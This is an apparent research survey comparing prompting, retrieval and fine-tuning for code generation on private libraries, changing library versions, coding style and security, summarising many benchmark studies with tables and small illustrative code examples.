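A company with no examples of its library in use still has the library's source code. Zhang and colleagues turned source code into training pairs. Each request gave a function's name, signature and description, and the target was the code inside the function. Training on these pairs made both models worse. Qwen's score fell from 23.4% to 19.8% on ndonnx and from 16.0% to 2.4% on numba-cuda. Llama's fell from 15.9% to 5.6% on ndonnx and from 8.1% to 1.3% on numba-cuda.

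This is probably because the targets show how to build the library, including its internal helpers and low-level code. A developer who uses the library needs to write calls to it, which may rarely appear in those targets. Source code in the prompt had a similar effect on numba-cuda, lowering Qwen's score with exact specifications from 25.0% to 5.1%, but made little difference on ndonnx.

Training on whole files did help models write Gleam, but any Gleam file is an example of how to write Gleam. For a library, the equivalent is code that calls it, such as the company's existing applications. *Learning from Execution* (2026) proposes putting a memory of earlier attempts in the prompt alongside the documentation, because programs that ran show how functions fit together and programs that failed show which mistakes to avoid. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged.

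### Retrieval with a stronger model

Retrieval looked better in an older comparison at Microsoft. In *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) used a DSL with about 700 functions, with names like `shared_teams.PostMessageToConversation`, for automating office tasks such as posting a message whenever somebody creates a form. They fine-tuned OpenAI's Codex with LoRA on 67,000 pairs of a description and a workflow. For prompting, they gave GPT-4 twenty retrieved examples and the definitions of all the functions in them. They had trained the search to treat two requests as similar if their workflows call the same functions, which resembles the idea behind LAIL.

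On 1,000 test requests, the two systems matched the reference workflows equally well. The share of workflows that the parser rejected was 5.3 percentage points lower for GPT-4, but the share with invented function names was 1.7 points higher and the share with invented parameters was 1.1 points higher. Bassamzadeh and Methani publish only the differences between the systems, not each system's rates. Their similarity score compares the sequence of function calls and ignores the parameters, and they didn't run the workflows.

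GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than Codex, so the result says little about which method is better for a given model. It does show that a team without access to a strong model's weights could get as far with twenty examples as with 67,000 training pairs and an older model. (Microsoft has since moved this task to small fine-tuned models, partly because retrieval and long prompts made the GPT-4 system slow, as Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*.)

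More examples helped here, unlike in most of the experiments on common languages. With an ordinary search, going from five examples to twenty cut the share of workflows with invented parameters by 15 percentage points and the share with invented function names by 7. Each new workflow can contain names that no model could predict, whereas a second or third Python example mostly repeats what the model has already learned. Definitions helped most when they accompanied examples of the same functions. When Bassamzadeh and Methani replaced these definitions with ones that merely resembled the request, the share of workflows with invented parameters rose by 5.7 points.

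Names are also a problem in software for vehicles, where reading the washer fluid level requires `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.WasherFluid.Level`. In *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) used only prompting because they had no access to the weights of the proprietary models they wanted to use. Their system prompt describes the programming environment, lists 745 functions and signals, and includes 22 worked examples. On 51 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's CodeBLEU score was 0.284 without the prompt, 0.340 with the prompt but no examples, and 0.491 with the full prompt.

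The researchers also tried parts of the prompt separately. The list of functions alone scored 0.264, slightly worse than no prompt at all. The 22 examples alone scored 0.429, and a short section with the output requirements and one sample program scored 0.454. Much of the gain may therefore come from showing the model the expected layout of a vehicle program. However, these are similarity scores, and the researchers had the models regenerate invalid code before scoring it. They didn't test what the programs do or include a fine-tuned model for comparison.

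### When the library changes

Retrieval has a practical advantage when a library changes, because a team can replace a page of documentation in minutes, while what a model learned in training stays the same. For example, SciPy removed `scipy.histogram` in favour of `numpy.histogram`, but a model trained on older code may still write the old name.

Recent models still do worse on library functions that change between versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, without tools, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 points on functions that had stayed the same in all versions and 86.1 on those that had changed, appeared or disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the newest versions. Letting three of the models reason at length raised their scores, but the gap still grew with each release.

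Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference. The models seem to have learned various forms of a function without learning which version each belongs to. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that documentation helps, but some of the gain probably comes from a clearer task, because the baseline was code with one call missing and the description also specified what that call should do.

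An outdated call can also be hard to notice. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of tasks for specific library versions, includes a case where a coding assistant failed even though it could search the web. The task needed a mathematical function that newer versions of PyTorch provide but projects with older versions must take from SciPy. To catch such errors, *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs each program under an old and a new version of the library, and discards tasks where the generated program passes under both.

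Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, measured more directly how much documentation helps. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from after December 2023 and tested 11 models whose training data ended before then. With only a short description of the change, 75% of the programs made some use of the new function or parameter, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. Multiplying each pair of figures suggests that the share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran roughly doubled, from 32% to 62%. When the models were also asked to reason first and then check their programs against the documentation, the share of adopting programs that ran rose from 66% to about 74%.

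Models had the most trouble with functions that stayed in the same place but changed in some detail, such as a parameter. With documentation, only 58% of the programs that adopted such a change ran. Some models did worse with documentation than without it. Across the 128 changes of this kind, CodeLlama-13B wrote 44 programs that adopted the change and ran when it had only the short description, but 17 when it also had the documentation. GPT-4o mini went from 94 to 87. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change conflicts more strongly with what the model learned in training, because almost everything else about the call is familiar. The ndonnx errors, which resembled NumPy, fit this explanation.

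The content of the documentation also matters. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B different information about 856 new or changed functions, on tasks that it had failed three times without help. The model solved 43.0% of the tasks when given the function's signature (its name and parameters), 50.0% when given the source code, and 67.2% when given examples of the function in use. With all the information together, it solved 71.4%. Adding the signature to the examples barely helped with new functions, but it raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose signature had changed, probably because an example shows one valid call without showing what changed. A team that announces a change should therefore supply both the signature and examples.

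Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on some of the functions and tested it on others. This helped little without documentation for the new functions, so training on today's library probably won't prepare a model for next year's additions. They also got poor results from knowledge editing, which changes a few weights to replace a single fact. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) defines a successful edit for an outdated function as one that makes the model write the new call in place of the old one without changing its output for unrelated code. For a simple renaming, a team may not need to edit the model, since ordinary software can replace the old call after the model has written it.

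None of these experiments trained a model on a private library and then changed the library, which is the situation a company would face. A base model has learned no patterns for using a private library, apart from those it carries over from similar public ones, so little in its training conflicts with up-to-date documentation. Fine-tuning on version 1 would teach it such patterns, and the results for public libraries suggest that the documentation for version 2 would then override them only partly. The company would probably have to retrain the model after every important change. For ndonnx, PriCoder took 16 to 28 hours on a server with eight graphics cards, almost all of it spent writing and filtering the examples. That is practical for a library with one or two releases a year, but awkward for one that changes every week.

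## How does each change the style of the code?

Even when a program calls the right version of every library function, its names, comments and error handling may follow the conventions of public code rather than those of the project it joins. Prompts and fine-tuning can both change this. In one direct test, two demonstrations changed a model's style much less than four sentences of written rules did. Fine-tuning on a project's own code makes names and structure more like the project's, though most of the evidence comes from small, older models and from similarity scores.

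### What counts as style

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) treat code style as a programmer's personal habits in writing source code. To see where models and people differ, they had five models write each of CoderEval's 230 Python functions ten times. They kept programs that passed the tests, threw out 286 that passed but were still wrong, and compared 1,179 distinct programs line by line with the human-written originals. They found 24 kinds of difference, in five groups. The rates below are averages over the five models.

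| Group | Example of a difference | Differences per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions and statements | `x += 1` or `x = x + 1` | 73.1 |
| Formatting | Blank lines between blocks, or none | 52.4 |
| Fault tolerance | Checking the input first, or not | 24.3 |
| Control flow | A `for` loop or a `while` loop | 18.0 |
| Meaning of names and comments | `i` or `index` | 7.5 |

Human and model code differed most often in which functions they called. In one task, the human version used the project's own `match_file_by_prefix`, while the models used Python's built-in `startswith`. A model given only the task description has no information about the project's own functions.

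GPT-4, the most capable of the five models, differed in style from the human version in 90% of its programs, and CodeLlama-7B in 66%. The projects had no particular style rules, and annotators judged the models' programs at least as readable as the human ones in 89.5% of cases and at least as concise in 76.5%, so GPT-4's higher rate doesn't mean that it wrote worse code. Teams often have difficulty with such code only because it is different.

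If style means choices that don't change a program's behaviour, fault tolerance is only partly a matter of style. A function that checks for zero before dividing behaves differently from one that crashes, so a model that learns a team's style may also learn the ways that team's programs fail.

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve style by adding written guidelines to the prompt, without demonstrations. The guidelines asked DeepSeekCoder-6.7B for readable, simple and robust code on 20 tasks that it could already solve. They came in a short and a detailed version, each placed either before the function's header or at the end of its docstring. All four prompts made the programs somewhat more robust and three made them slightly more readable, but only one made them more concise. Guidelines in the docstring cut the share of correct programs from 67% to below 40%. DeepSeekCoder was a base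 model, so a current assistant would probably handle such guidelines better. The researchers didn't count how many of the 24 kinds of difference remained, so the test can't show whether prompting brings a model closer to a particular team's style.

### What the measures miss

A linter checks source code against a fixed list of rules and reports violations, which researchers often call code smells. Pylint, a common linter for Python, warns about functions without docstrings, unused imports and overlong lines. It accepts both `parse_date` and `date_parse`, and by default it would warn about most functions at a company that bans docstrings. Cyclomatic complexity is one plus the number of branches in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. A function with a low value is easier to test, but the value can also be low because the function ignores awkward inputs.

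CrystalBLEU is a version of BLEU that leaves out token sequences found in nearly all programs. The score drops when a model chooses different variable names from those in the reference program, but also when it follows every house rule and solves the task in another way. Embedding similarity, which Freire and colleagues used, depends less on exact wording, so it may barely change when code breaks a naming rule.

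People often disagree when they judge whether code fits in. The three annotators who sorted the differences into 24 kinds disagreed 37.6% of the time on average before they discussed their answers. Two annotators who scored the programs' overall quality agreed more on conciseness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, than on readability, with 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

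### What input-output examples change

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, measured correctness, similarity and code smells in one experiment. They used 221 Python tasks and five optional additions to the prompt: two input-output examples, a request to think step by step, the persona of a careful developer, the function's signature, and a list of available packages. They tested every combination of additions, a full factorial design, which gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts per task and 7,072 in total. Each addition appears in half of the prompts, so its effect can be averaged over many combinations of the others. GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-22B each answered every prompt three times.

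The signature and the examples improved correctness most, although the examples had no significant effect for Mistral. GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1% with only the step-by-step request to 57.5% with both the signature and the examples.

The effect of examples on similarity to human-written code is less clear. Khojah and colleagues conclude that examples make programs less similar unless the prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning. But they also report that prompts with no additions had the lowest similarity for all three models. Llama3's CrystalBLEU score was 8.5% with examples alone and 7.5% with no additions. Examples may raise the score slightly when used alone but lower it when combined with other additions. Llama3's average score was below 17% for every prompt, so its programs shared little wording with the human ones.

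Code also had more smells when the prompt included examples or signatures. GPT-4o left docstrings out of 71% of its working functions when the prompt included examples, compared with 22% when the prompt combined a persona, a step-by-step request and a package list. Part of the gap may arise because examples let the model solve harder tasks, whose solutions have more smells, but the researchers think the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

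The persona, the step-by-step request and the package list each reduced code smells, but prompts with them had lower pass rates than prompts with examples or signatures. The study calls this a trade-off between correctness and maintainability. However, none of the three had a statistically significant effect on correctness, so a developer who uses them instead of examples or signatures mostly misses a gain in correctness. The persona also contains a style rule, since it describes a developer who avoids code smells and writes simple, clean code. Its effect is some evidence that written rules work.

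These style results need retesting on newer models. Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of the experiment but measured only whether programs passed their tests. They also cite Della Porta and colleagues, who studied 7,583 code files from developers' work with ChatGPT and found no notable differences in quality between kinds of prompt.

The weak effect on similarity is unsurprising, since input-output examples contain little information about style. For a function that converts nanoseconds to a time, one example gives the output `01:15:23+01:00` for the inputs 4523 and 3600. Every correct function returns that output, whatever its variable names, comments or layout. By contrast, a demonstration is itself code, so nearly every token in it reflects someone's style.

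### Demonstrations and written rules

*Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025) compared demonstrations with written rules by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Python tool that checks CSV files and computes statistics from them. The system prompt was either empty or contained two short functions in a minimalist style, rules against unnecessary checks and docstrings, or both. Bohr ran each version 40 times, then asked the model to improve its own program for readability, maintainability and error handling. About 99% of the programs passed a simple test, so the differences are almost entirely in style.

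| Measure | No guidance | Two demonstrations | Written rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the first version | 2,560 | 2,036 | 1,113 | 759 |
| Docstrings per function or class | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.379 | 0.280 |
| Functions per file | 3.17 | 4.41 | 1.99 | 2.21 |
| Tokens added in the revision | 266 | 268 | 175 | 126 |
| Growth in the revision | 10% | 13% | 16% | 17% |

The demonstrations shortened the program by 20%, and the rules shortened it by 56%. The demonstrations left the number of docstrings unchanged but led the model to split its program into more functions, perhaps because each demonstration was itself a small function. They shortened the program more when combined with the rules, removing another 32% of the tokens, plausibly because the rules specified which feature of the demonstrations mattered.

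Bohr concludes that rules keep restraining a program as it grows, while demonstrations only affect the first version. Programs written under the rules did gain fewer tokens when revised, but they grew more than the others in proportion to their length. The number of tokens added is probably the better measure if the revision calls for the same new checks in every program. However, this is one task with one revision, and the clearest result is that the programs written under the rules were still much shorter after the revision.

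In the same experiment, error checks per line of code rose from 0.049 to 0.064 under rules that discouraged such checks. This ratio can mislead because the program also became 56% shorter, measured in tokens. If the number of lines fell by the same proportion, the model wrote about 43% fewer checks.

### Training on one project or one developer

Fine-tuning can draw on thousands of samples of a team's style. Zlotchevski, Clement and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Exploring and Evaluating Personalized Models for Code Generation* (2022). They first compared the vocabulary of 930 Java projects and found that, in a typical pair, only 13% of one project's distinct words also appeared in the other. They then took a unit-test-writing model with 406 million weights and adapted it separately to each of 20 projects, using 651 to 2,842 pairs of a method and its test per project.

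Before this training, under 1% of the model's first answers were identical to the developer's test, and afterwards 4% to 6% were. The share with the same structure, ignoring names, rose from about 3% to 13% or 14%. The names also became more similar to the project's. The researchers measured this by weighting each name more heavily if it was frequent in one set of tests and rare elsewhere, then calculating the cosine similarity between the generated and human-written sets. They didn't report whether the generated tests ran.

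Prefix tuning, one of the study's four training methods, falls between fine-tuning and prompting. It freezes the model and trains about 10 million numbers that act like extra tokens in front of the input. It did about as well as training all the weights, so adapting to a project's style may not require changing the model much.

*Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) compares training a model on one developer's code with training it on the whole organisation's. The models trained on older changes by 136 developers at Apache and Spring, two organisations that publish Java software, and then filled in code missing from newer changes. Training on the organisation's code usually worked better than training on the developer's own, because there was far more of it. Organisation-level training significantly increased the number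 of completions that exactly matched the developer's code for 64% of the 136 developers with a 60-million-weight model, and for 11 of the 20 developers tested with Code Llama 7B. Training on the same amount of unrelated Java code didn't produce the same gains.

For most teams, this evidence favours one shared model over one for each developer. It is weaker evidence about style, because an exact match also requires the right functions, constants and logic. The whole gain might come from the model learning the organisation's class names.

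Newer work tries to separate style from content. *Style2Code* (2025) describes a model that receives a program to restyle, a reference example, and a vector of numbers that summarises features such as indentation and naming. During training, the model learns to connect the vector with the text of the example. A developer could then request a new style by supplying another example, so there would be no need to train a new model for each person.

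### How habits pass from training data to output

The fine-tuning loss rewards whatever recurs in the target programs, and this has a definite consequence for mixed habits. Suppose that a share q of the training functions have a docstring and that nothing in the requests predicts which ones. If the model gives a docstring the probability p, its average loss at that point is

```
−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)
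```

The fine-tuning loss is smallest when the model's probability of making each stylistic choice matches how often that choice appears in the training code. If 60% of the functions have docstrings, a well-trained model that samples at temperature 1 will write one about 60% of the time, reproducing the team's inconsistency. With greedy decoding, it will write one every time, turning the majority's habit into a rule. A team that wants neither result can make its code's style consistent before training on it.

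Comparisons between existing models also suggest that training data influences style. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, code from the small and large DeepSeekCoder models differed from human code in similar ways, while code from different model families varied most in formatting. CodeLlama and StarCoder2 sometimes wrote TODO comments or left commented-out code, which the DeepSeekCoder models and GPT-4 didn't do. The researchers infer that training data and method shape style more than model size does, though they didn't vary the data themselves.

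A more direct case is a small StarCoder model that was trained on Racket programs translated from Python. Experienced teachers then gave its Racket lower grades for style. Training on programs written by a larger model probably has a similar effect. For example, GPT-4 rewrote a one-line human function for reading version numbers as two statements with a comment above each, and a model trained on many such answers would probably learn to do the same.

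### One function in three versions

Suppose a company puts the noun first in function names, raises `InputError` for bad input and writes no docstrings. Its programmers also clean text with their own function `text_clean` and give `InputError` two arguments, the field name and the text, but nobody has written these habits down. A developer wants a function that turns text such as "14:30" into minutes after midnight. The invented code below shows what each method could plausibly produce.

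With the three rules in the prompt, the model might write:

```python
def minutes_parse(text):
    try:
        hours, minutes = text.strip().split(":")
        return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes)
    except ValueError as error:
        raise InputError(f"Invalid time: {text}") from error
```

This follows every rule but misses the unwritten habits. If `InputError` requires two arguments, the last line will itself crash when bad input arrives.

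Now replace the rules with two demonstrations, of which this is one:

```python
# Turn text such as "12.50 EUR" into a number.
def price_parse(text):
    parts = text_clean(text).split()
    if len(parts) != 2:
        raise InputError("price", text)
    return float(parts[0])
```

The model might then write:

```python
def time_parse(text):
    parts = text_clean(text).split(":")
    if len(parts) != 2:
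        raise InputError("time", text)
    return int(parts[0]) * 60 + int(parts[1])
```

This code looks much more like the company's. But for the input "ab:30" it raises Python's `ValueError` instead of `InputError`, because the model copied the demonstration's validation, which checks only the number of parts.

Finally, say that many functions in the company's code use a helper, `fields_split`, which cleans the text, splits it and raises `InputError` if the number of parts is wrong. Neither demonstration happened to use it, but a model fine-tuned on the company's code could have learned it:

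```python
def time_parse(text):
    hours, minutes = fields_split(text, ":", 2, "time")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes)
```

All three versions return 870 for "14:30", so an ordinary test wouldn't distinguish them. The last one raises the wrong error for "ab:30", as one would expect if the company's own functions have that bug.

The entries in the following table are inferences from this example and the experiments above, since no experiment here measured all three methods on the same conventions.

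| Convention | Written rule | Two demonstrations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for names | Likely | Likely if the names make it clear | Likely |
| A ban, such as no docstrings | Likely | Doubtful | Likely if the training code is consistent |
| Comments and layout | Only what the rule describes | Likely | Likely |
| The company's own helper functions | Only those it names | Only those they use | Likely for common ones |
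| Correct errors for all bad input | Likely | Only for the cases shown | Only if the training code does this |
| A rule introduced last week | Likely | Likely | Only after retraining |

For spacing and line length, a team needs none of these methods, because an automatic formatter can fix them after the model has finished.

### Changing the style of existing code

A team could also let a model write in its usual style, then ask for a rewrite. In *Out of style*, Munson, Ting and colleagues (2024) tested rewrites that should not change a program's behaviour. They gave StarCoder-15.5B and Code Llama 34B an instruction and one demonstration for each kind of change. They also fine-tuned CodeT5-small, which has only 60 million weights, on examples of each change.

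Tests alone can't evaluate such a rewrite, because a model passes them by returning the program unchanged. The researchers therefore compared three versions of each program: the input, the model's output and the expected result. Their measure, DiffCorrect, checks whether the model removed and added all the lines it should have, and no others. In the table, the first figure is the share of programs that passed both this check and the tests, and the figure in brackets is the share that passed the tests.

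| Change | StarCoder, one demonstration | Code Llama, one demonstration | CodeT5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python loops to list comprehensions | 36% (61%) | 41% (72%) | 55% (57%) |
| Add Python decorators | 26% (62%) | 23% (55%) | 0% (0%) |
| Add Java annotations | 0% (54%) | 0% (73%) | 41% (46%) |
| Case of Python variable names | 29% (81%) | 32% (80%) | 12% (31%) |
| Case of Java variable names | 0% (25%) | 0% (72%) | 7% (46%) |
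| Add Python docstrings | 83% (85%) | 13% (15%) | 12% (56%) |
| Move repeated Java code into a method | 0% (27%) | 0% (70%) | 2% (12%) |

The usual measures can fail badly. On Java annotations, Code Llama scored 0.97 on CodeBLEU and passed the tests 73% of the time, but it made the right change in none of the programs. Fine-tuning helped a far smaller model beat both prompted models on annotations and list comprehensions, but the smaller model did worse on decorators and the casing of Python names. Because the models differ so much in size, this comparison can't establish which method is better.

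Some of the zeros may also be due to a strict measure. In one published example, Code Llama correctly restored the name `numOfSock` but wrongly capitalized `a` and `b`. It also put spaces around the equals signs, which a line-by-line comparison counts as unexpected changes, although few reviewers would mind them.

All three models are old, so current ones should do much better at these tasks. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, also had trouble keeping restyled programs working, but they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only ten Java samples. With any model, the practical lesson from DiffCorrect is that a team asking for a change of style should check which lines changed as well as whether the tests pass.

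### Style over long sessions

A model can follow a rule well in one request but fail to apply it later. *From Tools to Teammates* (2025) tested this with simple conventions, such as starting every function name with `a_`, spread over a series of sessions. GPT-4o scored 0.94 with a single instruction, 0.93 with one full session, 0.79 with a short history of sessions and 0.30 with a long one. Llama-3.1-405B fell from 0.95 to 0.20. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such rules for longer.

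The models scored high on single instructions, so they could write the required names. They probably failed because they didn't find the rules that still applied among everything else in the history, so repeating those rules with each request should help. Coding agents do something similar when they load a repository's instruction file at the start of each session. But in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) found that agents in real projects followed some of these instructions consistently and others practically never.

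Fine-tuning should suffer less from this problem, because the model doesn't need examples in the conversation to follow a habit it has learned. But any code in the conversation also acts as a demonstration. If an agent spends hours in an old module that breaks the house rules, even a fine-tuned model could start breaking them too.

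## Does either make the code more secure?

A security hole changes what a program does only on inputs that ordinary tests don't include, so a model can do well on most of the benchmarks above and still write vulnerable code. Prompting and fine-tuning have both made generated code more secure. The prompts that worked best named the specific risk in a task, while the effect of general requests for secure code has ranged from tiny to very large. There is less evidence on demonstrations, and the gains from fine-tuning vary a lot between languages and benchmarks.

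### A function that passes its test

*SecPI* (2026) describes a request for a function that welcomes a user to a website after login. The model QwQ 32B wrote a working function with a security hole, which might look like this:

```python
def welcome(name):
    return f"<p>Welcome {name}</p>"

assert welcome("Ana") == "<p>Welcome Ana</p>"
```

The test passes, but if someone registers JavaScript between `<script>` tags as a name, it will run in the browser of anyone who sees the greeting. Replacing `name` with `html.escape(name)` fixes this, because the browser then displays the tags as text. The fixed version passes the same test, so the test doesn't detect the flaw. This weakness, called cross-site scripting, is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that most of the studies below use to classify flaws.

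### How researchers score security

Static analysis examines a program without running it. CodeQL, a common static analysis tool, turns code into a database and searches it for known dangerous patterns (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*). Its reliability depends heavily on the tasks. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) labelled 142 generated Python programs by hand for *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, and CodeQL's results matched only 43% of the labels. But Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed for *Secure-Instruct* and found that all of them were secure. Their benchmark draws partly on CodeQL's own examples, which probably favours the tool.

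Formal checking can prove that a dangerous input exists. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used Z3, software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Take this line of C, which reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the computer calculates the size in 32 bits, values above 2³² − 1 wrap round and start again from zero. For n = 2³⁰ + 1, the size should be 2³² + 4 bytes but comes out as 4, so the program reserves room for one integer and may then try to write a billion. However, the proof depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where this n causes no overflow, and the rest of the program might never allow such a large n. When the researchers tested seven selected flaws by running the code, six led to a crash or a successful attack.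 Both researchers founded the company whose tool did the checking, so independent replication would be useful.

Exploit tests run the program and attack it. The benchmark CWEval has 119 tasks, each with ordinary tests and security tests. BaxBench runs complete web back ends and attacks them. The most useful score counts only programs that pass both the ordinary tests and the security tests. A static analyser doesn't check whether the code does its job, so it can report no problems in a function that does nothing.

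### Asking for secure code

Blain and Noiseux gave each of five models 50 tasks, with and without an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The instruction lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Mistral Large wrote six fewer vulnerable programs and GPT-4o four fewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote one more. On tasks that involve allocating memory, the instruction made essentially no difference, even though it mentioned integer overflow, the mistake that the models kept making.

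Other studies have found much larger effects. Xu and colleagues tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on the CyberNative dataset. The models wrote safe programs for 21.8% of the tasks by default and for 84.3% when the prompt asked for secure code. A conference poster, *Poster* (2026), reports that security instructions reduced vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. The instructions worked least reliably when the requested function conflicted with security.

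The newer models may follow such instructions better, but the tasks probably matter too. Some CyberNative tasks ask for `strcpy`, a C function known for writing past the end of the space it is given. A model told to write secure code can easily replace it. Adding an overflow check is harder because the line that needs it looks ordinary. On CWEval, which uses real tests, the general request had a moderate effect. Across six open-weight models, it raised the share of tasks with at least one secure and working program among ten attempts from 49.7% to 61.9%.

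A prompt can also change the mix of flaws without changing their number much, as *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) argues.

### Secure and vulnerable demonstrations

If models copy habits from demonstrations, secure examples should lead to more secure code. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK* with 200 C and C++ functions that had a known vulnerability and a later repair. They gave each model either the vulnerable or the repaired version and asked it to write a different function, in a different domain, with the same programming style. They then prompted a language model to check whether the new function contained the original weakness.

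Averaged over six models, 48.7% of the new functions had the weakness when the example was vulnerable, and 45.4% had it when the example had been repaired. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any model. Wu and colleagues conclude that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from the prompt and that secure examples don't reduce them.

The data only weakly support the claim that vulnerable examples make models do worse. All six models did worse with them, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but with 200 functions in each group, the comparison for a single model could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The checking is also noisy. In another experiment in the same paper, language models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 at detecting vulnerabilities, where 1 is perfect.

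The design also limits how far the result applies to demonstrations in general. The repair may be a single line, and nothing in the prompt identified it or labeled the example as secure. The model then had to solve a different problem, where the same precaution might not apply. The experiment also had no group without an example, so it can't show whether a secure example is better than none. It does suggest that a team shouldn't expect a model to learn a precaution from secure code in the prompt if the prompt doesn't point it out.

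### Training on secure and insecure versions

Fine-tuning can use the vulnerable and repaired versions of a program to show the model exactly what to change. The conventional loss treats tokens that make code insecure like any others, but comparing the two versions identifies the tokens that the repair removed.

SVEN, which He and Vechev (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models for Code*, uses prefix tuning, so the model's own weights stay frozen. It trains two contrasting prefixes, one to make secure code more likely and the other to make vulnerable code more likely.

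SafeCoder, from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* by He, Vero and colleagues (2024), changes the weights. It applies the ordinary loss to the repaired code and adds a penalty for the insecure tokens:

```
L_insecure = − Σ_t log(1 − p(z_t))
```

Here z_t is an insecure token, and p(z_t) is the probability the model gives it. If the model gives the unescaped `name` in the greeting function a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, it is only 0.11. SafeCoder also trains on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. (Training a model to imitate insecure code, instead of avoiding it, can make its behaviour worse well beyond programming.)

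On 60 test scenarios, models trained with SafeCoder wrote secure code about 90% of the time, around 30% more than models instruction-tuned without it. They did about as well as before on general benchmarks. But real security fixes are hard to collect. A search of 145 million code changes produced only 465 good pairs of insecure code and its fix, covering 23 types of weakness.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the training data instead, using descriptions from the CWE catalogue. The first dataset has 856 pairs of programs. The models wrote a vulnerable program and then repaired it, and two static analysers had to confirm both the flaw and the repair. The second dataset has 15,600 secure programs without insecure counterparts. The table shows the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure on the researchers' own benchmark, the share that passed both kinds of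 test on CWEval, and the share that passed on HumanEval.

| Model and training | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure and working, CWEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, untuned | 47.6% | 8.9% | 25.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 60.6% | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, pairs | 64.4% | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B, secure programs | 69.8% | 22.9% | 35.6% |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 51.5% | 12.5% | 23.0% |
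| Mistral-7B, SafeCoder | 60.4% | 11.5% | 31.3% |
| Mistral-7B, pairs | 61.3% | 17.9% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B, secure programs | 66.4% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B, untuned | 48.8% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| CodeGen2-7B, pairs | 49.0% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| CodeGen2-7B, secure programs | 57.0% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| StarCoder-1B, untuned | 55.4% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| StarCoder-1B, pairs | 63.4% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| StarCoder-1B, secure programs | 67.5% | 7.4% | 10.9% |

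The CodeQL results look considerably better than the CWEval results. Training on secure programs raised CodeGen2's CodeQL score by eight points but left its CWEval score almost unchanged. CodeQL had also helped select the training data, so the models may partly have learned to write code that passes CodeQL's checks. CodeLlama's large gain on CWEval is more convincing, although some of it may come from learning to follow task descriptions. A version trained on the same amount of ordinary code would have helped separate that effect from an improvement in security.

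Training on pairs of insecure and secure programs nearly halved the HumanEval scores of the two weakest models, while CodeLlama and Mistral became better at ordinary programming. The insecure programs seem to have added little. When the researchers cut the dataset of secure programs to about as many programs as there were pairs, training on either dataset gave similar results.

The paper doesn't show whether the training protects against weaknesses outside the training data. The 15,600 secure programs cover 44 types of weakness, and so does the benchmark. SafeCoder's results elsewhere give some reason to doubt that it does, since both of its models did slightly worse on CWEval than the untuned versions.

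Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may also affect security. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless internet comments, the rate of warnings from two analysers rose from 14.4% to between 14.9% and 15.5%. When they used toxic comments instead, the rate rose to between 18.4% and 20.3% in two matching runs. Most of the warnings came from the linter Pylint, so this is weak evidence about actual vulnerabilities.

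### Naming the risk in the prompt

A general request leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. BRACE, the method of Xu and colleagues, asks one model for the risks in a task before another writes the program:

1. A selector model reads the task and lists a few weaknesses that could arise. For the greeting function, this should include cross-site scripting.
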